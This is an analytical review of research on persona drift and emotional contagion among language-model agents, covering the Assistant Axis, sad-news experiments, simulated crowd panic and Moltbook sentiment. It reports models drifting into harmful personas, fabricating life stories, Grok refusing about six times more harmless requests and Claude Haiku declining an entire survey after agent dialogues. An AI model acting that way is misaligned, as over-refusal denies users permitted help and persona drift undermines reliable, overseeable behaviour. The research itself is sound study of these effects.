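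Another possibility is that the agents lose their usual persona. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) compares three models' network activity when they answered as themselves with their activity when they played 275 other characters, from consultants to ghosts. The difference between the two averages gives a direction that the paper calls the Assistant Axis. When pushed far away from the assistant end, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 2 27B both wrote mystical, poetic prose. Bliss might therefore be what some models produce once the assistant persona has faded. The match is imperfect, because Qwen3 32B often invented a human life story under the same treatment, while its larger relative Qwen3 235B reached the bliss phases in dialogue.

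The agents may also have run out of things to say. A conversation that continues past that point will fill up with short, repetitive thanks, as Ana and Jacob's did with farewells. Lopez-Sola and colleagues guarded against this by counting a dialogue as reaching the final phase only if it had spent some time in the phases just before it. However, their judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was also one of the models in the dialogues.

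These explanations can all be true. Compounding describes how two agents might drift far in small steps, while the subject and the model's training may determine where they end up. An experimenter could test the persona explanation by holding one agent near the assistant end of the axis and leaving the other free to drift. If the pair still reached bliss, that would show that a pair can do so without both agents losing the assistant persona.

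The dialogues also affected what the models wrote afterwards. Lopez-Sola and colleagues left each dialogue in the model's context and then gave it questionnaires and safety tests. The models described the world as better and safer than they did without the dialogue. They also gave safe answers more often to requests for hazardous scientific information, except for the Claude models, which had almost no room to improve.

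Safe answers increased more after dialogues that ended in bliss. But most of the blissful dialogues came from different models than most of the others, and a dialogue about arithmetic also made DeepSeek's answers safer. The length and calm of a conversation may therefore matter more than its spiritual content. The dialogues also had some unwelcome effects. After a dialogue, Grok 4.3 refused about six times as many harmless requests, and Claude Haiku declined all 42 questions of a worldview survey, though it answered them all without the dialogue.

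### Catching a persona or losing one

An agent that no longer sounds like itself may have adopted its partner's persona or only lost its own. Pairing it with different partners should show which. If it is adopting their personas, it should begin to sound like a pirate after talking to a pirate and like a lawyer after talking to a lawyer. If it is only losing its own, it should drift in much the same direction with either partner.

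Some of the evidence points to spreading between agents, although studies of persona drift mostly show something else. The agents in Frisch and Giulianelli's storytelling experiment moved towards the word use of the opposite persona, and Claude Haiku's partners took up its habit of commenting on the conversation.

Lu and colleagues tested their target models in conversations of up to 15 turns, with three other language models playing the users. They ran 100 conversations on each kind of subject. The target models stayed close to their assistant persona while helping with code or writing, but drifted away from it when the user disclosed emotional problems or pressed them about AI consciousness.

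The latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in how assistant-like the next reply was, but only about 10% of the change from one reply to the next. The user's messages therefore seem to matter a great deal, but the models were not copying the user's persona. A model that receives a frightened confession may take on the role of a devoted companion rather than a frightened person. Because the latest message matters so much, an agent might recover quickly if its partner returned to a practical task.

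Lu and colleagues also found a way to limit the drift. At selected layers of the network, they changed the activity h as follows:

new h = h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

Here v is the direction of the Assistant Axis and τ is a minimum. If v has length 1, the minimum is 5 and the activity measures 2 along the axis, the formula adds the missing 3. If the activity measures 6, nothing changes. With this minimum in place, models gave nearly 60% fewer harmful answers to prompts designed to draw them into a harmful persona, and their scores on four tests of ability did not fall.

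Agents can also drift as they tell stories about themselves. Choi, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents*, had pairs of agents discuss 36 personal questions that psychologists devised to make strangers feel close. After every 12 questions, the agents filled in questionnaires on personality, relationships, motivation and emotion. Of 40 scales, 23 showed no significant change in the smallest Llama 3.1 model, compared with 6 and 7 in the two larger ones.

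The larger models tended to invent memories and inner lives, which then became part of the context for later answers. Small models more often replied that they were an AI, so they had less fiction to stay consistent with. The counts give only a rough idea of this difference, because a scale without a significant change isn't necessarily stable.

Assigning a persona did not reliably keep agents steady. GPT-4o stayed steady on 5 scales without a persona, 2 with an outgoing and goal-oriented one, and 6 with an emotionally sensitive one. The largest Llama model did better with a persona, staying steady on 16 scales with the outgoing one and 10 with the sensitive one. Choi and colleagues deliberately paired agents with similar personas, so their experiment could not show whether a persona spreads to an agent with a different one.

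Drift also occurs in ordinary work. In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied 57 long sessions with AI coding tools, donated by volunteers. They copied a session at several points and asked the copy an unrelated question, such as what its favourite programming language was. They then compared its answers with those it gave after meaningless filler text of the same length. A model might say it has no preferences after the filler, but choose Python and explain why after a real session.

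Of 23 models tested on one session, 17 scored at least 0.3 points lower on a 0-to-3 scale of how closely they kept to the usual assistant manner. The drop was often present at the earliest point measured and did not build steadily afterwards, unlike warmth in the equation above. It also persisted after the coding tool condensed the earlier conversation.

Unrelated sessions and shuffled ones changed the models' manner by a similar amount, so a particular partner's persona can't be the cause. Tone may still have spread in a more general way, because most coding sessions contain informal human messages and the filler contained none. One short exchange that reminded the model of its role mostly restored its usual manner. Ding and colleagues suspect that almost any such interruption might have worked, since comparison exchanges also had an effect.

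Finally, a persona can vanish because of a software fault. In February 2026, a personal agent called Paul, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5, began to write about Paul as someone else just after a series of automated "heartbeat" checks, which regularly prompt an agent to see whether there is anything to do. Fraile Navarro, who describes the case in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026), first suspected that these repetitive exchanges had worn the persona away.

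The software sent the persona instructions at the start of a session but left them out whenever the session resumed, although the conversation history was still there. When Fraile Navarro recreated this fault, 37 of 40 sessions went wrong, compared with none of the 20 in which every turn included the instructions. Fifteen heartbeat checks did no more damage than one. But the agent kept up the persona in all 20 sessions in which it had talked with a person who treated it as Paul before the instructions were lost.

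Some agents chatted normally again after the user pointed out the mistake, but they often had not recovered. When Fraile Navarro asked 18 of them whom he was talking to, only one still answered as Paul, and the other 17 answered as Claude.

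## Seeded emotions in groups and simulated crowds

An agent in a pair has only one partner to match, but an agent in a group may read an alarmed message and a calm one within seconds of each other, and several others may read its answer. Researchers have studied such groups by giving some agents a chosen emotion and observing the rest. One team used news stories to make agents sad, then put them into discussion groups of eight. Durupinar started panic, joy or anger in a few members of a simulated crowd.

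### Fifteen sad news stories

In *Large Language Models have Chain-of-Affective*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested models from eight families: GPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi. Their "chain-of-affective" is a sequence in which what a model reads changes the mood it expresses, and that mood then changes what it writes, what it reads next and how other agents respond.

To sadden a model, researchers gave it 15 sad news stories one at a time. After every third story, it filled in questionnaires designed for people, on subjects such as depression, aggression and jealousy. Depression scores rose in most models, while scores for aggression, jealousy and fear of disapproval hardly changed. The depression scores may have risen only because the models gave answers that fit the tragedies in their context.

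Xu and colleagues divide the models' response into three phases. Sadness builds up until about the eighth story, stays high until about the eleventh, and then declines in several model families, a decline they call "defensive numbing". Five measurements are weak evidence for three phases, especially since the numbing phase is only a fall between the last two. Forgetting could also explain the fall, because the models lost track of earlier material during the long runs and the researchers had to rebuild them from summaries of their self-reports and questionnaire scores.

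In another experiment, models chose which news stories to read from ten headlines with short summaries, over ten rounds. Most preferred negative stories, and models that kept choosing them became sad faster than models that had to read them. If agents on a social network also prefer to answer negative posts, those posts will get more replies even if they are no more contagious than cheerful ones.

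However, the preference depends on what counts as a balanced choice. The headlines came from seven categories: calm, happy, surprised, sad, angry, disgusted and other. If each category had an equal share, a model that picked at random would choose a sad, angry or disgusted story 43% of the time and a happy one 14% of the time. The models that chose the most negative news may also have been the most easily saddened, whether or not they could choose their news.

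Reading sad news had little effect on the models' skills. Their scores for translation, summarizing and answering factual questions typically changed by 1% or less, and some models wrote better story endings. A skills test would therefore probably not reveal that an agent had read sad news.

### One sad agent among seven, and seven around one

Xu and colleagues then had groups of eight agents discuss controversial topics. Some agents had received the sad news, and the others had instructions to keep a neutral or official style. Each group had either one saddened agent and seven neutral ones or the reverse, and its members came from either the same model family or different ones.

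When seven saddened agents from different families surrounded one neutral agent, the neutral agent strongly adopted their mood in every dialogue. A single saddened agent had only a weak effect on seven neutral ones, and evaluators found biased statements in about 33.3% of those dialogues. Xu and colleagues conclude that the majority determines the group's mood.

Each setting had only 14 to 17 dialogues. A rate of 33.3% would fit 5 dialogues out of 15, in which case the true rate could plausibly be from 12% to 62%. Even a rate of 100% in so few dialogues is compatible with a true rate of about 80%. The bias figure is therefore very rough, but seven saddened agents almost certainly have a strong effect on one neutral agent.

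The scoring method makes this contrast more convincing. The researchers counted a dialogue as a case of spread if at least one neutral agent showed signs of influence. With one saddened agent and seven neutral ones, 79% of dialogues would count if each neutral agent had an independent 20% chance of being influenced. The method therefore favoured the single saddened agent, which still had less effect.

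But the experiment doesn't show that being in the majority matters. Seven saddened agents write about seven times as much sad text as one does, and all of it goes into the neutral agent's context. A model that continues the tone of what it has read would give the same result even if the number of agents sharing a mood had no effect of its own.

To test whether the number of saddened agents matters or only how much they write, a researcher could pair one neutral agent with one saddened agent that writes seven messages for each one its partner writes. If this has as much effect as seven saddened agents writing one message each, the volume of text explains the result. Testing groups with three, four or five saddened agents would also help, because a majority effect should jump once more than half the group is sad, whereas a volume effect should grow more evenly.

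The researchers also gave the model families roles, according to how often they passed on a mood or caught one:

| Role | Behaviour | Families |
|---|---|---|
| Initiator | Starts and strengthens a mood | Kimi, Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek |
| Absorber | Catches the group's mood when in the minority | Kimi, OpenAI's GPT |
| Firewall | Keeps its own tone despite pressure | Gemini, GLM, Grok with an official style |

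Kimi and Grok each appear twice, so the roles can't be fixed traits of a family. The roles are also based on very little data. If the eight families took turns as the lone neutral agent in the mixed groups, each would have done so about twice. The firewall role is particularly hard to reconcile with the 100% rate. Either Gemini and GLM were never the lone neutral agent in those dialogues, or they took on the mood as the other models did.

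Xu and colleagues also report that the settings in which mood spread most strongly had the most biased or polarized statements. They compare this to the way strong emotion makes people more prone to bias. This pattern would matter more in practice than their other findings if it held up.

With only four settings, though, much else varied along with the spread of mood. In a group with seven saddened agents, each of the seven might write something biased because of its own sad reading, without any agent influencing another. An evaluator may also be quicker to see bias in an emotional statement than in a flat one that makes the same claim. And every group contained at least one saddened agent, so there is no base rate for bias on these topics. It would be more informative to count only the neutral agents' biased statements and compare them with those of neutral agents in a group with no saddened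 members.

### How the simulated crowd works

Durupinar studied crowds of 10 to 26 agents that move around a virtual space. In older crowd simulations, the programmer writes the contagion in. One of them, ASCRIBE, calculates how much emotion flows between two people by multiplying the sender's expressiveness, the strength of the channel and the receiver's openness. Durupinar's program has no such rule. Emotion can spread only through a loop that each agent repeats about every 3.5 seconds:

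1. The agent perceives its neighbours. It can see people up to 8 metres away unless something blocks the view, and it can hear a scream from 20 metres in any direction. The program puts these perceptions into words.
2. The language model, usually Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, interprets the description in the light of the agent's personality, goal, memories and current mood. It returns a target for valence and another for arousal.
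3. The program moves the agent's stored mood halfway towards the target.
4. The model also chooses a face, a gesture, a sound and a way of moving from fixed lists. The neighbours perceive these choices at their next updates.

Conventional software handles the walking, so the model never has to work out how to get round a pillar.

The halfway rule lets personality affect how fast panic spreads. In tests of single agents, an alarmed crowd gave a nervous agent an arousal target of 0.80 and a stable one a target of 0.37. Starting from zero, the nervous agent reaches an arousal of 0.40 at its first update, above the panic cutoff of 0.35. If the stable agent's target stays the same, its arousal rises to 0.19, 0.28, 0.32 and just under 0.35 in its first four updates. It passes the cutoff at the fifth, about 14 seconds after the first, and by then the nervous agent may have screamed several times.

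An agent with a panicked mood may not look panicked. When Durupinar gave agents a panicked mood but described a peaceful scene, the nervous ones frowned, moved in agitation and shielded themselves every time, while the stable ones kept a neutral face and walked on purposefully. No agent screamed or made any other sound, because nothing in the scene called for it. Agents that look calm can interrupt a chain of panic even when their stored mood has changed.

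### Panic along a line

Durupinar placed 26 agents in a lane 80 metres long and made four at one end panic. The prompts described no setting or emergency, so the other agents' alarm had to come mainly from what they perceived. Across 30 different crowds, agents panicked about 1.04 seconds later for each metre of distance from the initial four. Panic therefore spread at roughly 1 metre per second, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.49.

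Panic often died out before reaching the end of the line. Within 12 metres of the seeds, 97% of agents panicked at some point. In the next four 12-metre stretches, the shares were 69%, 31%, 21% and 15%. On average, panic spread 63% of the way along the line, but this ranged from 19% in one run to the full length in others.

Durupinar calculated the speed from the 278 agents that panicked, out of 660 that could have. This leaves out agents that would have panicked after the run ended, which may make the front look faster than it was. If every scream had panicked everyone within earshot at their next update, the front could have covered 20 metres every 3.5 seconds, or almost 6 metres per second. It moved much more slowly, evidently because many agents needed more than one scream or stayed calm.

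Durupinar then muted the agents' signals to find out which ones carried the panic:

| What agents could perceive | Updates in which they were panicked | Updates in which they perceived an alarm signal | Share panicked when they perceived one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 60% | – | – |
| Voices only | 48% | 53% | 78% |
| Gestures only | 31% | 31% | 80% |
| Movement only | 17% | 0% | – |
| Faces only | 16% | 7% | 60% |
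| Nothing | 9% | – | – |

Voices carried the most panic because they reached the most agents. An agent that saw an alarmed gesture was just as likely to be panicked as one that heard an alarmed voice, but agents could only see gestures in front of them. The movement row has a zero because fleeing was the only movement that counted as an alarm signal and no agent fled, though some became agitated.

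The channels also overlap. Voices alone preserved 77% of the effect above the 9% floor, gestures 43%, movement 16% and faces 14%, for a total of 150%. Seeing someone take cover presumably adds less information for an agent that has already heard a scream.

The model receives all these signals as words, even a "voice", so it can't be startled by a sound. The signals differ in how many agents receive them and what they mean to those agents. Faces and gestures are visible from the same places, but gestures had about three times the effect. In their logged reasoning, agents took a fearful face as a sign of how someone else felt, but took shielding as a sign of danger. This is closer to social appraisal than to mimicry. However, the last column of the table also includes panic left over from earlier signals, so it doesn't measure only how agents react to a gesture or a face.

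### Nervous crowds and calm leaders

Panic can also begin without a seed. Durupinar put 24 agents in a building where an alarm was sounding and told them it might be a real emergency, a drill or a mistake. The crowds differed in their average score, from 0 to 1, for neuroticism, a personality trait that involves a tendency to worry.

| Average neuroticism | Updates in which agents were panicked | Updates with visible alarm | Panicked agents over time |
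|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 30% | 4% | 1% at the start, 37% near the end |
| 0.6 | 83% | 70% | 10% at the start, 97% by the middle |
| 0.9 | 92% | 98% | 33% at the start, 100% before the middle |

In the least nervous crowd, almost a third of updates met the definition of panic, but very few of those updates showed panic. Their average valence was only −0.25, which is closer to unease.

Durupinar attributes the rise in panic in the nervous crowds to agents alarming one another. The gradual increase fits this, and so does the finding that an agent's mood tended to worsen after its neighbours looked alarmed. But nervous agents also react strongly on their own, and in this experiment their neighbours were nervous too. The analysis controlled for an agent's current mood and the density of the crowd, but not for its neuroticism. Repeating the experiment with all the agents' signals muted would show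 how much panic the alarm bell causes by itself. The bell may well cause most of the panic at a neuroticism of 0.9, where a third of the crowd was panicked within the first tenth of the run.

Durupinar reduced visible alarm in a crowd by replacing two or four ordinary members with calm agents, which were organized, sociable and hard to upset. Nobody told them to lead, but they called out reassurance at almost every update. Among the rest of the crowd, visible alarm appeared in 46% of updates with no calm agents, 40% with two and 31% with four.

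The underlying mood changed much less, with panicked updates falling from 77% to 75% and then 69%. With four calm agents, visible alarm was a third lower but panic was only a tenth lower. An observer watching only faces and gestures would have overestimated how much the crowd had calmed down.

Some of the improvement may have come from having fewer agents to raise the alarm, rather than from reassurance, because each calm agent replaced an ordinary one that might have screamed. Testing a crowd with four silent, expressionless agents in the same places would show how much of the drop this explains.

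### When anger spreads as fear

In the examples so far, the crowd took on the emotion of the seeded agents. In another scene, 18 agents hurried towards a gate 2.4 metres wide, and Durupinar replaced up to four of them with angry, disagreeable provocateurs. The figures below are the shares of updates in which the other agents showed anger or fear when there were zero, two and four provocateurs.

| Crowd | Anger | Fear |
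|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8% → 13% → 14% | 30% → 34% → 45% |
| Disagreeable | 31% → 47% → 54% | 3% → 8% → 18% |

Ordinary agents mostly reacted to angry people with fear, and only the disagreeable crowd became much angrier. If agents just copied emotions, anger should have spread in both crowds. The reaction seems to depend on how the receiver interprets the anger, for example as a threat or an insult.

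Durupinar also made the disagreeable crowd less neurotic than the other, so that it would not simply become anxious. The lower neuroticism could explain why it showed less fear, but probably can't explain the anger, since a less neurotic crowd should be harder to upset.

Measurements of valence and arousal don't distinguish anger from fear, so a researcher who used only those might have reported that the provocateurs' mood had spread equally to everyone.

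Joy is harder to assess. With one elated agent in a concert audience of 14, average valence rose from 0.11 to 0.52, and agents became more positive after their neighbours showed positive signals. But the agents' prompts stated that they were at a live concert, and there was no audience without an elated agent for comparison. Arousal also rose, but neighbours' positive signals did not predict the rise, so Durupinar attributes it to the setting. In the tests of single agents, a celebrating crowd lowered a nervous agent's valence to −0.18. In its reasoning, the agent described the crowd's energy as slightly threatening.

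### Does panic behave like an epidemic?

Researchers who simulate crowds often borrow the equations epidemiologists use to describe how a disease spreads. In an SIS model, people go from susceptible to infected and back to susceptible, as with colds. In an SIR model, they go from susceptible to infected to recovered and then stay immune, as with measles.

Let I be the share of a crowd that is alarmed. In the SIS model, it changes at this rate:

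change in I = β × I × (1 − I) − γ × I

The first term represents alarmed agents alarming calm ones, at a rate set by β. The second represents alarmed agents calming down, at a rate set by γ. The ratio β/γ is the basic reproduction number, R₀, which is the number of others that one alarmed agent would alarm in an otherwise calm crowd before calming down itself. If R₀ is above 1, the alarm grows until the two terms cancel out:

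plateau = 1 − 1/R₀

The SIR model has a separate share S of susceptible agents:

change in S = −β × S × I

change in I = β × S × I − γ × I

Because recovered agents never return to S, the alarm eventually runs out of agents to infect and dies away.

Durupinar compared the SIS and SIR models with 20 simulated crowds that left a building for a safe assembly area and waited there, in runs of 180 seconds. On average, the alarmed share rose from 5% to 47% within 20 seconds, then fell and levelled off at 22%. The SIS model was off by about 7.6 percentage points and the SIR model by 12.8. The agents have no immunity, so it makes sense that SIS fits better. But when Durupinar lowered the arousal cutoff that defines panic to 0.25, the two models fitted about equally well.

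The median R₀ across runs was 1.4, which implies a plateau of 29%. The observed average of 22% would imply an R₀ of about 1.3. This mismatch is minor, since a median and an average from different calculations need not agree. The differences between runs matter far more. The final share of alarmed agents ranged from 0% to 76%, and a plateau of 76% would require an R₀ above 4, so no single number describes how contagious panic is in these crowds.

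The SIS model cannot reproduce the peak either, because in that model the current level of alarm alone determines what happens next. In the simulation, the alarmed share rose quickly past 22% but later stayed at 22%. Something else must have changed in between, and the obvious explanation is that the agents had reached safety.

A lasting plateau isn't proof of contagion, either. Suppose agents ignore one another, but at each update 2% of the calm ones become alarmed on their own and 7% of the alarmed ones calm down. The crowd settles where the two flows are equal:

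0.02 × (1 − I) = 0.07 × I, so I = 0.02 / 0.09 = 22%

This is the observed level, with no agent influencing any other. Agents sometimes became alarmed on their own, as the 9% in the muted line shows, so the muting experiment is much better evidence of contagion than the epidemic curve.

Durupinar also tested whether panic needs a critical mass, as some theories of crowds assume. If it did, two alarmed neighbours would have more than twice the effect of one. Adding this effect to the SIS model did not improve the fit, so these crowds show no sign of a threshold.

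### A different model, and no wave

With GPT-4o mini in place of Gemini, the seeds barely showed alarm, and no other agent panicked in any of 20 runs. The seeds' average valence was −0.31, compared to −0.94 with Gemini. Durupinar had given them a very nervous personality to keep them panicked, but that trait has little effect on GPT-4o mini.

The other agents might have panicked if they had seen anything alarming. In the single-agent test, GPT-4o mini responded to an alarmed crowd with a valence of −0.49 and an arousal of 0.56, well within the definition of panic. A researcher could test this by putting a few Gemini seeds into a crowd of GPT-4o mini agents.

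The amount of panic also varied between experiments using Gemini. Agents were panicked in 23% of updates in the runs that Durupinar compared with GPT-4o mini, but in 60% in the muting experiment, which used the same scene. The contrast between muted and unmuted crowds is more reliable than either number, since those crowds had the same members.

The prompts encourage agents to be emotional. The model has to play a person in a crowd, and at every update it has to revise its feelings and choose from a list of expressions that includes "Scream". Durupinar acknowledges that some influence between agents is built in, and presents how emotion spreads, not the fact that it spreads, as the finding. One sentence in the prompt lets the agent decide how much the others affect it, and removing that sentence made little difference in tests of single agents. But every version of the prompt still required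 a new feeling. An agent that prepares software releases isn't asked to revise its feelings every few seconds, and might be much less affected by a colleague's alarm.

The evidence for spread from one update to the next is also uneven, because the link in the seeded evacuation disappeared within runs. The crowds were small and nobody has compared them with real ones, so the speed of 1 metre per second is not evidence of how fast people panic.

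### Simulated cascades and real ones

Many researchers hope to use agents as stand-ins for people, for example to predict how the public might react to a crisis. For this to work, the agents would have to pass on emotions much as people do. *S³* (2023), a simulated social network, used a language model to predict users' next emotional state from their profile, history, current mood and incoming messages. Its predictions agreed well with real data.

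That is easier than simulating a whole conversation, because the model can rely on a real user's history. When models write both sides, the conversation tends to be too pleasant. *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (2025) found that simulated chats were significantly more positive than two collections of human chats and had less of the disagreement that makes moods change. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 came closest to the human pattern.

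Anger seems especially hard to reproduce. In *Modeling Event-Conditioned Emotional Expression Response with LLM Agents*, Marigliano, Carragher and Carley (2026) ran 537 American and Canadian personas on GPT-4o mini. The personas wrote posts over ten rounds, reading their neighbours' earlier posts. The researchers compared the personas' emotions with Facebook reactions to the same events, including the US Supreme Court's decision to overturn *Roe v. Wade*, which had protected the right to abortion.

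The personas reproduced some broad patterns, such as older people showing less anger about the decision. But they expressed too little anger overall, and more detailed prompts made this worse. When Marigliano and colleagues added moral values, personality and emotional cues to the basic demographic facts, the average anger score fell from 0.23 to 0.10, while fear rose from 0.06 to 0.46 and sadness from 0.10 to 0.57. On Facebook, right-leaning users also clicked "Haha" more often, whereas right-leaning personas were only less emotional.

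Some of the mismatch may come from the measures, because clicking a button differs from writing a post and Facebook has no button for fear. The experiment also can't show whether emotions spread between the personas, because all of them could read their neighbours' posts.

Simulated people may also be too similar. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) argues that agents act like an "average persona". In one number-choosing task, a model reproduced people's most popular choices (33, 50 and 66) but chose less popular numbers far too rarely. Contagion may depend on the unusual people these simulations leave out, such as the first person to scream. In the GPT-4o mini crowd, for example, the model muted the seeded agents' nervousness and no panic spread.

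*Emotion Diffusion in Real and Simulated Social Graphs* (Qiang, 2025) compared whole cascades, the chains of replies along which an emotion can travel. The real cascades came from Reddit's world news forum and involved about 9,000 users and more than 13,000 replies. A DeepSeek model wrote the 100 simulated cascades, each with four users replying in turn.

The real network was far more complex than the simulated one. Some users returned repeatedly, pairs argued with each other, and groups formed around divisive topics. The tone often changed along a chain as people disagreed or became sarcastic, while replies in the simulated chains mostly kept the tone of the first message.

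Much of this difference comes from the design. No simulated user appeared in more than one chain or spoke twice, so there could be no regulars, arguments or groups. The steady tone is more informative, but Qiang suspects it comes partly from the prompts, which specified an emotion. The simulation was too simple to show whether agents can produce a more complex cascade.

In a separate test, Qiang began with a neutral message and asked for neutral replies. A sentiment classifier labelled 26 of the 31 replies positive, and nearly all the replies in the next round. Because the opening message was neutral, the first positive replies must have come from the model's own tendency to write positively rather than spread from it, unless the classifier mistook politeness for cheerfulness. To compare agent cascades fairly with human ones, a researcher could take the reply structure of real Reddit threads,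 have agents write the messages and let each agent return to a thread whenever its human counterpart did.

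## Sentiment and conflict on Moltbook, a social network of agents

Moltbook is an internet forum where AI agents post, comment and vote, and people may only read. It works much like Reddit, with topic communities called submolts. No researcher planned its communities or disputes, so researchers can use it to study whether tone spreads between agents outside an experiment.

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 and became famous within days, because its agents appeared to claim consciousness, start a religion about lobsters and declare hostility to humanity. In March, Meta said it was buying the site and hiring its founders, Matt Schlicht and Ben Parr, according to Fortune's *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it’s acquiring Moltbook* (2026). The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’* reports that they would join Meta Superintelligence Labs, the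 company's AI research unit.

Moltbook is still running and by June listed about 2.9 million registered agents, but most of them seem inactive. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) found only about 185,000 active agents in its analysis of over 4 million posts and 19 million comments.

### Who writes on Moltbook

Most of the agents run on OpenClaw, a program that people install on their own computers. One file describes the agent's personality, and another, from Moltbook, explains how to use the site and suggests topics. Every four hours or more, the agent looks at new posts and decides whether to write anything. Its owner can also tell it at any time what to post. Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook* suggests that owners' instructions range from "Post about whatever you want" to the full text of a post, but points out that comments arrive too fast for people to have written them all.

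In its first days, Moltbook could not keep people from posting. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) cites the news site 404 Media, which found that a person could post as any agent, and the security firm Wiz, which found that roughly 17,000 human accounts controlled the 1.5 million agents the site claimed to have.

Li used the timing of posts to tell agents that ran on their own from agents that people prompted. For each agent with at least five posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. An agent with gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours scores about 0.2, and one with gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours scores 1.3. Of 9,838 agents, 15.3% scored below 0.5, which Li takes as a sign of autonomy, and 54.8% scored above 1, which Li takes as a sign of human influence.

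Irregular posting is weak evidence of human influence, though, because an agent that decides at each check whether to post will also post irregularly. Li's main test of the method uses a 44-hour shutdown, after which every agent needed new login details, but Li's accounts of the results seem contradictory. Li reports in one passage that irregular agents returned first, making up 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours, but says in another that regular agents resumed before people re-engaged.

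Li also traced six viral themes to the earliest post on each. The first posts about consciousness, the lobster religion and cryptocurrency came from agents that posted irregularly. The first manifesto against humanity came from an agent with a score of 0.88, in the ambiguous range. But such posts fell from 0.43% of all posts to 0.06% after the shutdown, and Li concludes that people had been sustaining the theme. Agents' habit of writing about "my human" probably came from Moltbook's instructions, which used the phrase. The origin of the sixth theme, secret languages, is unclear.

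None of the six themes began with a clearly regular poster, but this is weak evidence because Li could score only four of the first posters. About 85% of all scored agents were not regular, so four agents picked at random would include no regular one about half the time.

The evidence about particular episodes is better. Li cites Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who traced several viral screenshots to human marketing accounts or to posts that did not exist on Moltbook. Li also found that four accounts wrote 32% of the comments in the early data, almost all on 5 February. When these accounts commented on the same post, their comments were typically about 12 seconds apart, which suggests a coordinated script.

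Humans therefore started at least some of the episodes that made Moltbook famous, but nobody knows what share of ordinary posts humans direct. Any measurement of tone on the site mixes agents' reactions to one another with the effects of their owners' instructions.

### Do agents neutralize negativity?

Ben chaabane and colleagues analysed 2.9 million posts and 1.5 million comments dated 27 January to 6 May 2026. Li counted 3.86 million comments on the site by 10 February, so the dataset is missing many comments.

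The table shows how often each kind of message received each kind of reply. The last row shows the replies to negative messages after the researchers shuffled the replies at random.

| Message | Negative replies | Neutral replies | Positive replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 29.7% | 53.4% | 17.0% |
| Neutral | 17.4% | 55.6% | 27.0% |
| Positive | 11.3% | 43.6% | 45.1% |
| Negative, with replies shuffled | 19.6% | 53.7% | 26.7% |

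Negative messages on Moltbook get more negative replies and fewer positive ones than chance would predict, with a difference of 10 percentage points in each case. Ben Chaabane and colleagues conclude that agents mostly neutralize negativity, because more than half of the replies to negative messages are neutral. But that share is practically the same when the replies are shuffled, so a negative message does not make a neutral reply more likely.

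The researchers set three tests for recovery from negativity. Fewer than half of the replies to negative messages should be negative, more than half should be neutral, and negative messages should get positive replies more often than positive messages get negative ones. Moltbook passes all three, but it would also pass if replies were unrelated to the messages they answered. The shuffled replies are 19.6% negative and 53.7% neutral, which meets the first two tests. The third test requires the ratio of the two reply rates to be above 1. That ratio is 1.50 in the real data and would be about 1.37 in the shuffled data, because positive replies are more common than negative ones overall.

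Comments are also less neutral than posts. About 80% of posts are neutral, compared with 54% of comments. Comments are more often negative (20% versus 8%) and more often positive (27% versus 12%). Spam and differences in which posts attract comments may explain much of this gap, but it is hard to call it neutralization.

The most active agents may account for much of the match in negative tone. Only 20,309 agents wrote the comments in the archive. When the researchers removed the most active 10% of agents, the share of negative replies to negative messages fell from 29.7% to 23.5%. They did not report a new shuffled rate for the remaining agents, so it is unclear how much of the match was left.

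### How much could topic explain?

The shuffling mixed replies about different topics, so part of the match could come from topic, as in the example of data breaches and houseplants. In *The Rise of AI Agent Communities*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) provide some of the missing information about topics. They sorted 106,136 English posts from roughly the site's first week into six themes and labelled their sentiment.

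| Theme | Share of posts | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness and identity | 30.9% | 13.8% | 10.8% |
| Code and infrastructure | 22.0% | 23.1% | 12.2% |
| Tokens and markets | 18.0% | 19.2% | 8.8% |
| Greetings and community life | 15.7% | 56.2% | 5.7% |
| Security threats | 8.0% | 11.7% | 12.5% |
| Helping humans | 5.4% | 52.8% | 7.6% |

These figures allow a rough calculation that neither group of researchers made. If agents ignored the tone of each post and replied with the usual mix of tones for its theme, 10.5% of replies to negative posts would be negative, compared with 9.9% of all replies. Under the same assumption, 35.4% of replies to positive posts would be positive, compared with 25.4% of all replies.

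These broad themes could therefore explain a good part of the match in positive tone. Many positive posts are greetings, and a greeting usually gets a friendly answer. But the themes explain almost none of the match in negative tone, because the share of negative posts varies too little from theme to theme. Narrower topics might explain more. If one scam angers hundreds of agents, posts and comments about it could all be negative without influencing one another.

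### How long negativity lasts

Ben chaabane and colleagues' table also allows an estimate, again not their own, of how long negativity lasts along a chain of replies. The reply to a negative message has a 29.7% chance of being negative. To get the chance for the next reply, one adds up the routes through a negative, a neutral and a positive first reply:

0.297 × 0.297 + 0.534 × 0.174 + 0.170 × 0.113 = 0.200

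Repeating the step gives 18.2% for the third reply, and the chance approaches 17.7% for later replies. After a positive opening message, the chances for the first three replies are 11.3%, 16.0% and 17.3%. The tone of the opening message changes the chance by 18 percentage points for the first reply, 4 for the second and 1 for the third.

The calculation assumes that only the message just before a reply affects the reply's tone, that the same table applies throughout the chain, and that a chain is equally likely to continue whatever its tone. The first assumption is doubtful because an agent may read the whole thread. An angry post could then affect the fifth reply directly, and its influence would last longer than the calculation suggests.

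The archive allows a partial check of the second assumption. Given the tones of the first replies, the table predicts that later replies would be about 18% negative, 52% neutral and 30% positive. The actual shares were 20%, 61% and 19%. Ben chaabane and colleagues are right that later replies were more neutral, but neutral replies replaced positive ones, and the negative share barely changed, from 19.6% among first replies to 19.9% among later ones.

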